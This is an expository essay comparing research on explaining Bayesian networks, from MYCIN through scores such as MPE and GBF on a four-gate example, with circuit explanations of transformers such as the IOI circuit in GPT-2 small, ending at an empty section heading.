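# What research on explaining Bayesian networks teaches about circuit explanations of neural networks

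## Bayesian networks, circuits and the need to explain them

A Bayesian network represents uncertain knowledge using a set of variables, arrows showing which variables depend directly on which, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Since the 1980s, engineers have built diagnostic programs on such networks, many of them for medicine. Users wanted reasons as well as answers, and researchers began to study how to explain a Bayesian network's conclusions. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is far larger and acquires its abilities through training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often explain one behaviour of a model by identifying a small part of its computation, called a circuit.

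In both fields, an explanation often consists of a few parts of a large graph, presented as the reason for a result. But the parts of a neural network don't come with known meanings, and this affects nearly every comparison between the two kinds of graph. Whoever builds a Bayesian network gives each variable a name and a meaning ("fever", "gate B defective"), and the laws of probability then determine the exact answer to any question about those variables. Anyone with a neural network can also compute its output exactly by running it, but training leaves its internal parts as unlabelled numbers. Someone has to work out what a part does before using it in an explanation, and they may get it wrong.

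### What a Bayesian network is

Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, define the network as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying the distributions gives the probability of any complete assignment of values:

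P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa(x₁)) × P(x₂ | pa(x₂)) × … × P(xₙ | pa(xₙ))

Here pa(xᵢ) stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint assignments, too many for anyone to write down a probability for each. The formula needs only a table for each variable and its parents, which an expert can often fill in when there are two or three parents. Missing arrows keep these tables small, because a variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it once the values of its parents are known. The probabilities can come from data, published studies or an expert's judgement.

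*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 1990) contains a small example to which the formula applies. Harry starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. The cause could be a cold or an allergy, and only a cat sets off the allergy. The joint probability is P(cold) × P(cat) × P(allergy | cat) × P(sneezing | cold, allergy). Henrion and Druzdzel give the cold a probability of 0.08 and the cat 0.1. A cat sets off the allergy with probability 0.8, and a cold or an allergy each causes sneezing with probability 0.9, independently of the other.

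The prior probability of a cold, before anyone observes Harry, is 0.08. The evidence is the set of observed values, here just the sneezing. The posterior probability of a variable is its probability given the evidence, which for the cold is 0.52. This is the sum of the joint probabilities of all assignments that contain both sneezing and a cold, divided by the sum for all assignments that contain sneezing.

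The arrow in this network points from cold to sneezing, but the inference goes the other way. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, list this as one of the things that confuse users. They also describe a subtler difficulty. Observing one variable can make two independent variables dependent, or the reverse, so the pattern of influence changes as evidence comes in even though the drawing stays the same.

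### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

The wish for explanations is older than Bayesian networks. It developed around MYCIN, a program from the 1970s. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* describes MYCIN as an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. An expert system is a program that applies specialists' codified knowledge to a particular case. MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. One rule concluded with strength 0.8 that an organism was *Neisseria* if it was round and tested negative on a Gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye.

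During a consultation, MYCIN prompted the physician for facts, and the physician could type WHY or HOW in reply. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which the physician types WHY when prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN then prints, in English, the rule it is evaluating. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside the hospital, the rule assigns strength 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

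If the physician types WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up a level and gives the goal of identifying the organism, which knowing its family would help to do. HOW moves down a level, to how a condition was established. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN names the rule that established it and the strength of the conclusion. For the Gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question where the physician entered the result.

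MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, and at each goal it recorded which rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. It produced an explanation by translating part of this record into English, so the explanation matched the steps the program had actually taken. Circuit researchers would like to guarantee the same for their explanations but usually cannot.

Matching a program's steps was not always enough to explain its conclusions, though. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, describes a review of the program's poor answers to users' questions. Many were poor because the rules did not include the reasons their conclusions followed from their conditions. A physician who already knew the medicine needed only a reminder of the rule, but a student could read an accurate trace and still not see why any of it was true.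 Similarly, a correct list of a circuit's components may not explain how they produce the answer.

According to the same retrospective, the facility began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The developers then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor. They eventually listed five reasons for wanting a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Circuit researchers mostly have the first two in mind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will help people predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and find and fix its errors.

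In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), 146 physicians rated fifteen possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Imitating physicians' thought processes ranked in the middle, at 0.64, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

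People have relied heavily on this striking ranking, but it has limits. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Nearly half of all respondents had no experience with computers. Lacave and Díez cite the work as an experiment showing that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice when they do not understand how the machine reached it. A questionnaire cannot show that, because it recorded only what doctors said they wanted and did not compare their responses to advice given with and without reasons. Later user studies examined how explanations affect people.

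### From rules to probabilities

MYCIN attached a number called a certainty factor to each rule (the 0.8 above is one) and had its own functions for combining them. Heckerman (1985) showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the original definition of these numbers was inconsistent with the functions. With a repaired definition, the scheme was valid only if the rules formed a tree and the pieces of evidence were independent of one another, both when the hypothesis was true and when it was false. Heckerman noted that these conditions rarely hold in practice. He later wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* with Shortliffe, who had helped create certainty factors. They argue that belief networks, another name for Bayesian networks, overcome many of the certainty factor model's limitations.

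Bayesian networks were in one sense a return to an earlier approach, since the first diagnostic programs, from 1959 and the 1960s, were explicitly Bayesian, as *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) points out. Many AI researchers then gave up on probability because it seemed intractable and not expressive enough to represent what experts know. The factorisation formula removed much of the concern about tractability, and working systems existed by the early 1990s. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes one of them, Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases.

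"Normative" in that title means that the program follows a standard for how one ought to reason, whether or not people reason that way. They often do not, and psychologists had documented systematic errors in human judgements of probability. Henrion and colleagues saw those errors as the reason for having the software, much as weak mental arithmetic is the reason for having calculators. But a program that corrects people's intuitions will sometimes contradict them, and its users then need an explanation. Henrion and Druzdzel asked, "Are we forced to choose between the unreliable and the inexplicable?" Lacave and Díez say the main disadvantage of the Bayesian approach is that its inferences are difficult to explain.

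Their answer was no, and they also doubted half of the premise. Many experiments had shown that people do not reason by the laws of probability, but surprisingly few had shown that people reason by certainty factors. The field clearly gave up the ready-made trace, but it did not simply trade a human way of thinking for a mathematical one. MYCIN's steps were already sentences, whereas a Bayesian network computes a posterior by summing and multiplying over every assignment that fits the evidence, and a printout of those sums would not help anyone understand the result.

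Researchers therefore had to design explanations. One early candidate was the most probable explanation, the most likely complete assignment of values given the evidence. In *Qualitative Verbal Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Druzdzel took another approach, generating sentences that describe how the variables affect one another. Progress in practice was slow. In 2002 Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had, and in 2020 Hennessy and colleagues still found it unclear which information from a network is best to give its users.

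### The four-gate example

A toy case is useful for comparing such designs because the right answer is known. *Most Relevant Explanation* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2009) uses an electrical circuit with four gates, A, B, C and D. Each gate is open and blocks the current unless it is defective, in which case it is closed and lets the current through. One route from input to output passes through A alone, and the other passes through B and then either C or D. Current therefore flows if A is defective, or if B and at least one of C and D are defective.

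The gates fail independently, with these prior probabilities:

| Gate | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|
| A | 0.016 |
| B | 0.1 |
| C | 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 |

The Bayesian network for this circuit has four gate variables without parents and an output that depends on all of them. Yuan and colleagues include intermediate nodes and make the connections slightly unreliable, so that, for instance, current gets past a defective B with probability 0.99. With perfect connections, the calculation can be done by hand. The gates have sixteen combinations of healthy and defective, and those that let current through have a total probability of about 0.039.

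Now suppose that someone observes current at the output. There are three basic explanations: A is defective, B and C are both defective, or B and D are both defective. A's defect is rare, with a probability of 0.016, but sufficient by itself. B and C each fail far more often, but the explanation requires both to be defective, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, almost the same as A's. For B and D the probability is 0.01. These probabilities don't clearly favor one explanation, and methods of explanation that sound equally reasonable pick different gates.

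### A transformer as a graph

Most circuit research studies transformers, the design behind current language models. The standard model to study is GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through twelve layers for each token position. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. The heads and the MLP all read from the stream and add their output back into it. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

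Components only add to the stream, so the input to each one is a sum of what earlier components wrote. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how this yields a computation graph. Its nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that reads its output. Like a Bayesian network, the graph is directed and has no cycles.

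The two kinds of graph are less alike than they look. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow is a claim about independence, and in a good network many arrows are missing. In a transformer, nearly every component connects to everything after it because they all share one residual stream. The edge counts that Chen and colleagues report imply about 32,500 edges for GPT-2 small. Readers can learn almost nothing from the graph alone about which connections matter for a given behaviour, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

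Researchers experiment on a network by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on one other input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour, and they test it by ablating everything outside it.

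### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit, and still the field's most common test case in 2026, comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They generated such sentences from fifteen templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

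A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that do something close to this. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other classes include heads that make the correct answer less likely, and backup heads that copy the name only when the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled.

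To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it. They took the averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. Zero ablation had given them noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a typical level of activity and 0 is an arbitrary value. They left the MLPs intact. The circuit therefore ran alone only in a loose sense, because the model cannot do the task at all with every MLP after the first layer removed.

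How closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour is its faithfulness. In the original study the circuit's logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87%. (Wang and colleagues also tested completeness and minimality: whether the circuit had left anything out, and whether it contained anything it did not need.) Later work often uses a normalised score:

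F = (circuit score − empty score) / (model score − empty score)

The empty score is the model's score when everything the circuit could contain has been ablated. Subtracting it removes the part of the score that the model gets with no circuit at all. F is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the model. It can exceed 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, so a higher F is not always better.

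A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on the choice of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads on newly generated IOI sentences and got F = 0.956 with mean ablation but only 0.644 with resample ablation. Bayesian networks don't have this problem, because summing over an unobserved variable's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, is the one correct way to remove it from a calculation. Transformers have no such rule for removing a head. A faithfulness score therefore describes the circuit together with the replacement values, and a report that gives the score without the ablation method is incomplete.

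Wang and colleagues had to justify the name of each class of heads separately. For the Name Movers, they checked whether a head, given the internal representation of a name, would raise the logit of that same name. The name ended up among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head, which is good support for the label. They tested the Duplicate Token Heads less thoroughly, on random sequences of tokens, and list further tests that they had no time to run. Two other heads match the known pattern of "induction heads", which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In the IOI circuit, their output instead marks the position of the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. A head's label describes what it did in particular tests, and the same head may do something different on another kind of sentence.

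## Choosing what the explanation is meant to explain

The IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences from fifteen templates. Calling it an explanation of "how the model identifies indirect objects" would extend the claim to many sentences nobody tested. Readers can't judge a circuit until they know what it is supposed to explain. Builders of expert systems had similar trouble with the word "explanation", and they worked out some distinctions that help here.

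### Evidence, model and reasoning

Lacave and Díez sorted explanation methods for Bayesian networks by whether they explain the evidence, the model or the reasoning. Harry's sneezing can illustrate all three.

An explanation of the evidence gives values of the unobserved variables that would account for the observations. For Harry, the explanation might be that a cat in the house has set off the allergy. Researchers call this kind of inference abduction, and in medicine it is called diagnosis.

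An explanation of the model describes what the network contains, without reference to a particular case. For example, Druzdzel's method turns part of Harry's network into the sentence "Cold is very unlikely (p=0.08)". Experts can use such explanations to find mistakes in a network they are building, and novices can use them to learn about the subject.

An explanation of the reasoning shows how the evidence led to the conclusion. For instance, sneezing raised the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52 because colds usually cause sneezing. Lacave and Díez also include in this category why a system did not reach a conclusion the user expected, and what it would have concluded from other observations. If Harry had also seen a cat, the probability of a cold would be only 0.11.

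Even in this tiny network, an explanation of the evidence can seem to contradict the conclusion. The most probable explanation of the sneezing, meaning the most probable complete set of values, is that Harry has no cold, a cat is present and he is allergic to it. Given the sneezing, this combination has a probability of 0.48, just ahead of a cold with no cat and no allergy at 0.47. But the total probability of a cold is 0.52, because some less likely combinations also include one. A user who asked why the program had printed 0.52 would therefore get an explanation in which Harry has no cold. That explanation correctly identifies the most probable combination, but it doesn't show how the program calculated 0.52. Lacave and Díez say of such methods that "there is no analysis of the reasoning process".

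Neural networks have no real counterpart to this search for hidden values. The hidden variables in Harry's network are unknown facts about the world, such as whether there is a cat. But a transformer's hidden parts are steps in its own computation, so anyone who runs the model on a prompt can read off all their values and has no need to find the most probable ones.

Circuit researchers also have to decide which parts of a network to mention. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) illustrates this problem with a well-known teaching network about chest disease. When a patient is short of breath, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but it must also give a value for everything else, including the X-ray result and whether the patient has visited Asia. A method that can leave variables out picks bronchitis alone. Circuit researchers make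 the same kind of choice among thousands of connections, but they need to base it on something other than the probability of hidden values.

### Where circuits fit

A graph of a model's computation on one prompt is an explanation of reasoning in Lacave and Díez's sense. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* are examples, although they trace the computation through a more interpretable substitute for the model. An account based on a model's weights is closer to an explanation of the model, because it describes what a component would do with any input. Many studies include both kinds of explanation. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers typically find circuits by combining causal experiments with close manual reading of weights and activations.

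A circuit for a whole task, such as IOI, fits the scheme less neatly because it explains reasoning but summarises hundreds or thousands of cases in one graph. Such a summary makes sense only if the model handles all those cases in much the same way.

The choice of score also partly determines what a circuit explains. The IOI score is the difference between two names' logits, so the circuit explains why the model prefers one name to the other. A component that raised both logits equally would leave the score unchanged, even if it was the reason the model predicted a name at all. Renooij's *Surfing the waves of explanation* lists this contrastive form, "why P instead of Q?", among the lessons of social science about how people explain things. It is a good form for a circuit study, provided the write-up states what Q is.

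Explaining a medical Bayesian network teaches the reader some medicine, because the network contains its builders' medical knowledge, whereas explaining GPT-2's weights teaches the reader about GPT-2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this and treat the neural network itself as the thing to explain, with its application secondary. They therefore want more than the usual faithfulness score, which compares only outputs. An explanation has "explanatory faithfulness" if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A circuit that reproduces the model's answers could still fail this test.

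Lacave and Díez also distinguish description from comprehension. A list of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit is a description, while the account of what each class of heads does aims at comprehension. Automated searches produce only the list, which somebody then has to interpret.

Explanations also differ in scale. Lacave and Díez call an explanation "micro" if it justifies a change in a single node by changes in its neighbours, and "macro" if it follows whole paths from the evidence to the conclusion. Circuit researchers work at both scales. For example, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* finds circuits that account for an intermediate feature and circuits that account for the final output.

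The right explanation also depends on who receives it. Lacave and Díez distinguish a user's knowledge of the subject from their knowledge of the reasoning method, since a physician may be an expert on heart disease without knowing what a likelihood ratio is. In IOI, any reader can tell who received the drink, so only the method is difficult. An explanation in terms of attention heads and residual streams helps only people who have studied transformers.

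### Explaining a decision

Derks and de Waal added a fourth category, explanation of decisions, which covers whether the user has enough evidence to act and, if not, what to find out next. One tool is the same-decision probability, the probability that the user would make the same decision after learning facts that are still unknown. In their example, a doctor will conclude that a patient smokes if the probability of smoking is above 55%. Learning that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer raises that probability from 50% to 84%. The same-decision probability is also about 84%, so there is roughly one chance in six that further facts would reverse the conclusion.

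People who want to act on a circuit also need this sort of check. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a reason to hesitate before editing a model's addition circuit to change how it does arithmetic. They studied six tasks in five models and defined a task's circuit as the attention heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Under their main search method, these shared components made up a median of 89% of the circuit for an individual prompt. For most tasks, removing them did more damage than removing random components.

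Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. With a second search method, the gap was 5.4 points. The engineer's edit would probably damage much besides arithmetic. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but the shared neurons made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The components explain something important about how these models work, though what they explain may have little to do with addition in particular.

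### One task, several mechanisms

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) is the most direct test of what happens when a question is posed vaguely. It starts from the usual automatic method for finding a circuit, in which a researcher collects prompts for a task, scores every edge on every prompt for its effect on the output, averages the scores and keeps the highest-ranked edges. This method returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

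To see what this can hide, they deliberately mixed prompts from different tasks. One was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the prompt lists objects and their boxes and the model must name the contents of one box. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, they kept the top 5% of edges and obtained these faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
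|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. It shares 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 15% with only the addition circuit. Someone who had just the mixed circuit and its scores would see no sign that it combined two mechanisms. It was large enough to contain both because 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges is about 50,000.

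The effect of mixing appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with the main method of scoring edges, and in seven of nine tested with a cruder method. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

Nobody would mix addition and entity binding by accident. The more worrying possibility is that one ordinary task already contains several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and ran it on 200 test prompts from other variants. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than an estimate of the noise. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

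| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

On GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred both ways. Even the order of the names mattered. A circuit found on sentences beginning "When Mary and John" scored 0.52 on sentences beginning "When John and Mary", where the dedicated circuit scored 0.85. In entity binding the position of the object mattered. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on prompts about the last one, against 0.93 for that variant's own circuit. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that at 0.80.)

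Fewer than a third of pairs transfer both ways, but this count probably overstates how many mechanisms there are. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some failures also come from poor circuits. The Qwen circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for every other list length scored at least 0.82 on those same prompts. All six of its pairs count as one-way transfers, which reflects the quality of that circuit more than the model's mechanisms. The noise estimate also covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. That second choice matters, because two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58, where 1 means identical sets of edges.

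Rai and colleagues put most weight on the seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions, but these are not all equally strong. In one pair, the other variant's circuit scored 0.96 and the variant's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. In the clearest IOI cases, labels such as "Person X" replace the names, and transfer failed in both directions in all three models. On GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, against 0.83 for the labels' own circuit, and the circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, against 0.73. This suggests that GPT-2 handles "Mary" and "Person X" in at least partly different ways, and that a circuit found on names should not be named after the whole task.

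Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts into groups that the model seems to process alike and then finds a circuit for each group. They used a clustering algorithm to group prompts for which similar edges matter. When they mixed whole tasks, each group contained prompts from only one task, in all three models.

Within a single task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, clustering put nearly all prompts in groups made up mostly of one variant. The groups' circuits then separated the two variants clearly in four of the seven pairs, whereas random grouping showed a boundary in two. On the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants, because the automatic rule typically returned ten groups when there were two or three variants. For now the method is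 useful for suggesting where a task might divide, but someone still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

Another remedy is to specify more exactly what the circuit should leave out. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, note that ordinary text exercises several skills at once, so a circuit for one skill includes parts of others. They make two altered copies of each text, one to expose the other skills and one to expose what the model would predict from the last word alone. They then keep only the paths that appear for the original text but for neither copy. These paths can't reproduce the model's output by themselves, so the usual faithfulness test no longer applies. Instead, they tested the paths by removing them, and the model then almost never produced its original answer.

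Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks were nearly interchangeable, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two groups tested different things. Li and Subramani removed whole components and measured the damage, while Rai and colleagues kept selected connections and tested whether they were enough. Two tasks can share most of their components but connect them differently. Similarly, Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that the model reused the same components for IOI in four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to a language. Whether two prompts use "the same mechanism" therefore depends on whether one compares components, connections or signals, and researchers should state which they compared.

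### The complaints of 2002

Lacave and Díez concluded in their review that there were only isolated proposals, none of them satisfactory for the people who would use the systems. Much of the research had never even reached a prototype. Where software existed, users could at best choose from a menu with a few options. They also found that no method had tried to hold a dialogue or took account of what the user knew, even by separating novices from experts. They may have been a little unfair about dialogue, since their review describes a tutoring program called B2 that accepted questions in natural language.

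The complaint about implementation doesn't apply to circuit research, because circuits are found by experiment and researchers have to write the software to find one before they can report it. They often share that software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models and a website where people can explore the graphs.

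The complaint about dialogue still holds in part. Users of the *circuit-tracer* library can annotate a graph, set a feature to a new value and watch the output change. This lets them answer the "what if" questions that Lacave and Díez counted as part of explaining reasoning, and it offers much more than a menu. But users must know which feature to change, and they must interpret the result themselves.

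The library still lacks a user model. Its main functions are to compute a graph, display it and let people intervene on it, and none of these depends on whether the person is a specialist or a beginner. This matters little while circuit researchers are mostly explaining models to one another, but it would matter a great deal to a safety auditor or a doctor who had to rely on the explanation. Renooij, surveying Bayesian networks about two decades after Lacave and Díez, still saw a need to involve users more, but also warned that effective explanations are not always accurate. Developers who adapt circuit explanations to make them clear to a particular reader will need to check that the adapted version is still true of the model.

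## Scoring a candidate explanation

Once someone has decided what to explain, there are usually many possible explanations. Researchers on Bayesian networks have proposed several scores for ranking them. In the four-gate example, an observer sees current at the output and wants to know which defects let it through. Each score looks sensible, but the top-ranked explanation is A, B, or B together with C, depending on which score is used.

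*What is an Optimal Diagnosis?* (Poole and Provan, 1990) uses the circuit to show this kind of disagreement. The paper assumes perfect connections, as do the calculations below unless otherwise noted.

### Ranking by probability

Every score needs the probability of seeing current at all. Current gets past B's route if B is defective and at least one of C and D is too:

P(C or D defective) = 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.235

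P(B's route conducts) = 0.1 × 0.235 = 0.0235

P(current) = 1 − (1 − 0.016) × (1 − 0.0235) = 0.0391

The simplest score is the posterior probability of a single defect. A defect in A guarantees current, so its posterior is 0.016 / 0.0391 = 0.409. If B is defective, current flows with probability 1 − 0.984 × 0.765 = 0.247, because A might also be defective or C or D might complete the route. B's posterior is therefore 0.1 × 0.247 / 0.0391 = 0.632. The same calculation gives 0.439 for C and 0.292 for D, so B is the best single cause. The four posteriors add up to more than 1 because several gates can be defective at once.

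Judea Pearl, whose 1988 book did much to establish Bayesian networks, proposed ranking complete assignments instead. The most probable explanation (MPE) is the assignment h to all the unobserved variables that maximises P(h | e), where e is the evidence. Only three assignments matter much here:

| Defective | Sound | Prior probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | A, D | 0.984 × 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.0133 | 0.340 |
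| A | B, C, D | 0.016 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.0110 | 0.282 |
| B, D | A, C | 0.984 × 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.0084 | 0.214 |

The maximum a posteriori assignment (MAP) works the same way for a chosen subset of variables. For each assignment m to the subset, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways r of filling in the other variables:

MAP = the m that maximises Σ P(m, r | e), summed over r

If the subset is all four gates, MAP and MPE agree. With a smaller subset, the answer can depend on which gates the user picks. If the user picks A and B, MAP returns "A sound, B defective", with probability 0.591. If the user picks A and D, MAP returns "A defective, D sound", with probability 0.368, against 0.340 for both being sound. The two answers contradict each other about A, although the network and the observation are the same.

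### Saying too little and saying too much

"B is defective" is the most probable single defect, but a defect in B alone can't let any current through. Yuan and colleagues call such an explanation underspecified. When explanations can differ in length, ranking them by posterior probability favors short ones, because adding a claim to an explanation can never make it more probable. Kwisthout's *Most Inforbable Explanations* gives a medical example. For a patient who is short of breath and coughing, "the patient is ill" might have probability 0.95 and "the patient has pneumonia" 0.8, yet a doctor would nearly always prefer the second. For the four gates, the most probable single statement, whether about a defect or not, is "D is sound", at 0.708. Its probability was higher before anyone saw the current (0.9), so it doesn't explain the current.

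MPE avoids this problem by requiring a value for every variable, which makes it overspecified. Once B and C are defective, the soundness of A and D adds nothing to the explanation, and the user can't tell from the answer which values matter. The probability of the best assignment also shrinks as the network grows. Adding ten unrelated gates, each sound with probability 0.9, would multiply it by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and lower it from 0.340 to 0.12. In real diagnostic networks with tens or hundreds of target variables, Yuan and colleagues put this probability at perhaps one in a million, which makes it hard to base any decision on the assignment.

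Poole and Provan concluded that the best diagnosis depends on what it is for. Suppose that repairing a defective gate earns $1 and repairing a sound one costs $1. Then only B is worth repairing, since only B is more likely than not to be defective, even though B can't be the only defect. If there is also a $10 penalty for leaving a defective gate in place, it is worth replacing all four. Neither decision involves choosing among the three basic explanations. This is a good argument for someone repairing the circuit, but it doesn't help a user who wants to understand why current is flowing. Poole and Provan partly admit this when they list "what is wrong?" as a question their approach has trouble answering.

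### Comparing an explanation with its alternatives

Another approach reverses the conditional probability and scores an explanation by its likelihood, P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. This rules out "D is sound" but doesn't distinguish between the serious candidates. With perfect connections, every set of defects that guarantees current has a likelihood of 1. Of the 80 ways to call some or all of the four gates defective or sound, 37 tie for the highest score, including "all four are defective".

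The generalized Bayes factor (GBF) divides the likelihood by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is false:

GBF(h; e) = P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

Here "not h" covers every other state the gates could be in, each weighted by its probability. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2011) defines the most relevant explanation (MRE) as the assignment with the highest GBF, which need not include every variable.

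If A is sound, current needs B's route, so A's GBF is 1 / 0.0235 = 42.6. For B and C together, the calculation first removes the cases in which both are defective:

P(current | not both B and C) = (0.03912 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) = 0.02449

GBF = 1 / 0.02449 = 40.8

For B and D, the same steps give 34.0. The scores side by side:

| Explanation | Posterior | Likelihood | GBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| D sound | 0.708 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
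| B defective | 0.632 | 0.25 | 15.5 |
| A defective | 0.409 | 1 | 42.6 |
| B and C defective | 0.383 | 1 | 40.8 |
| B and C defective, A and D sound | 0.340 | 1 | 38.2 |
| B and D defective | 0.256 | 1 | 34.0 |
| All four defective | 0.0006 | 1 | 25.6 |

GBF puts the three basic explanations near the top, marks B alone down for being insufficient, and marks the complete assignments down for their extra claims. The last effect has a simple cause. When h guarantees the evidence, the formula becomes

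GBF = (1 − P(h)) / (P(e) − P(h))

which rises with the prior probability P(h). Every added claim lowers P(h), so it lowers the score. The penalty is therefore on improbability and only indirectly on length. Adding "A is sound" to "B and C are defective" costs almost nothing (40.8 falls to 40.4), because A was very likely to be sound anyway.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys suggested a scale for ordinary Bayes factors on which 30 to 100 counts as very strong. All three basic explanations score in that range. GBF clearly separates good explanations from bad ones here, but its ranking of A above B and C means much less.

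### Small changes, different winners

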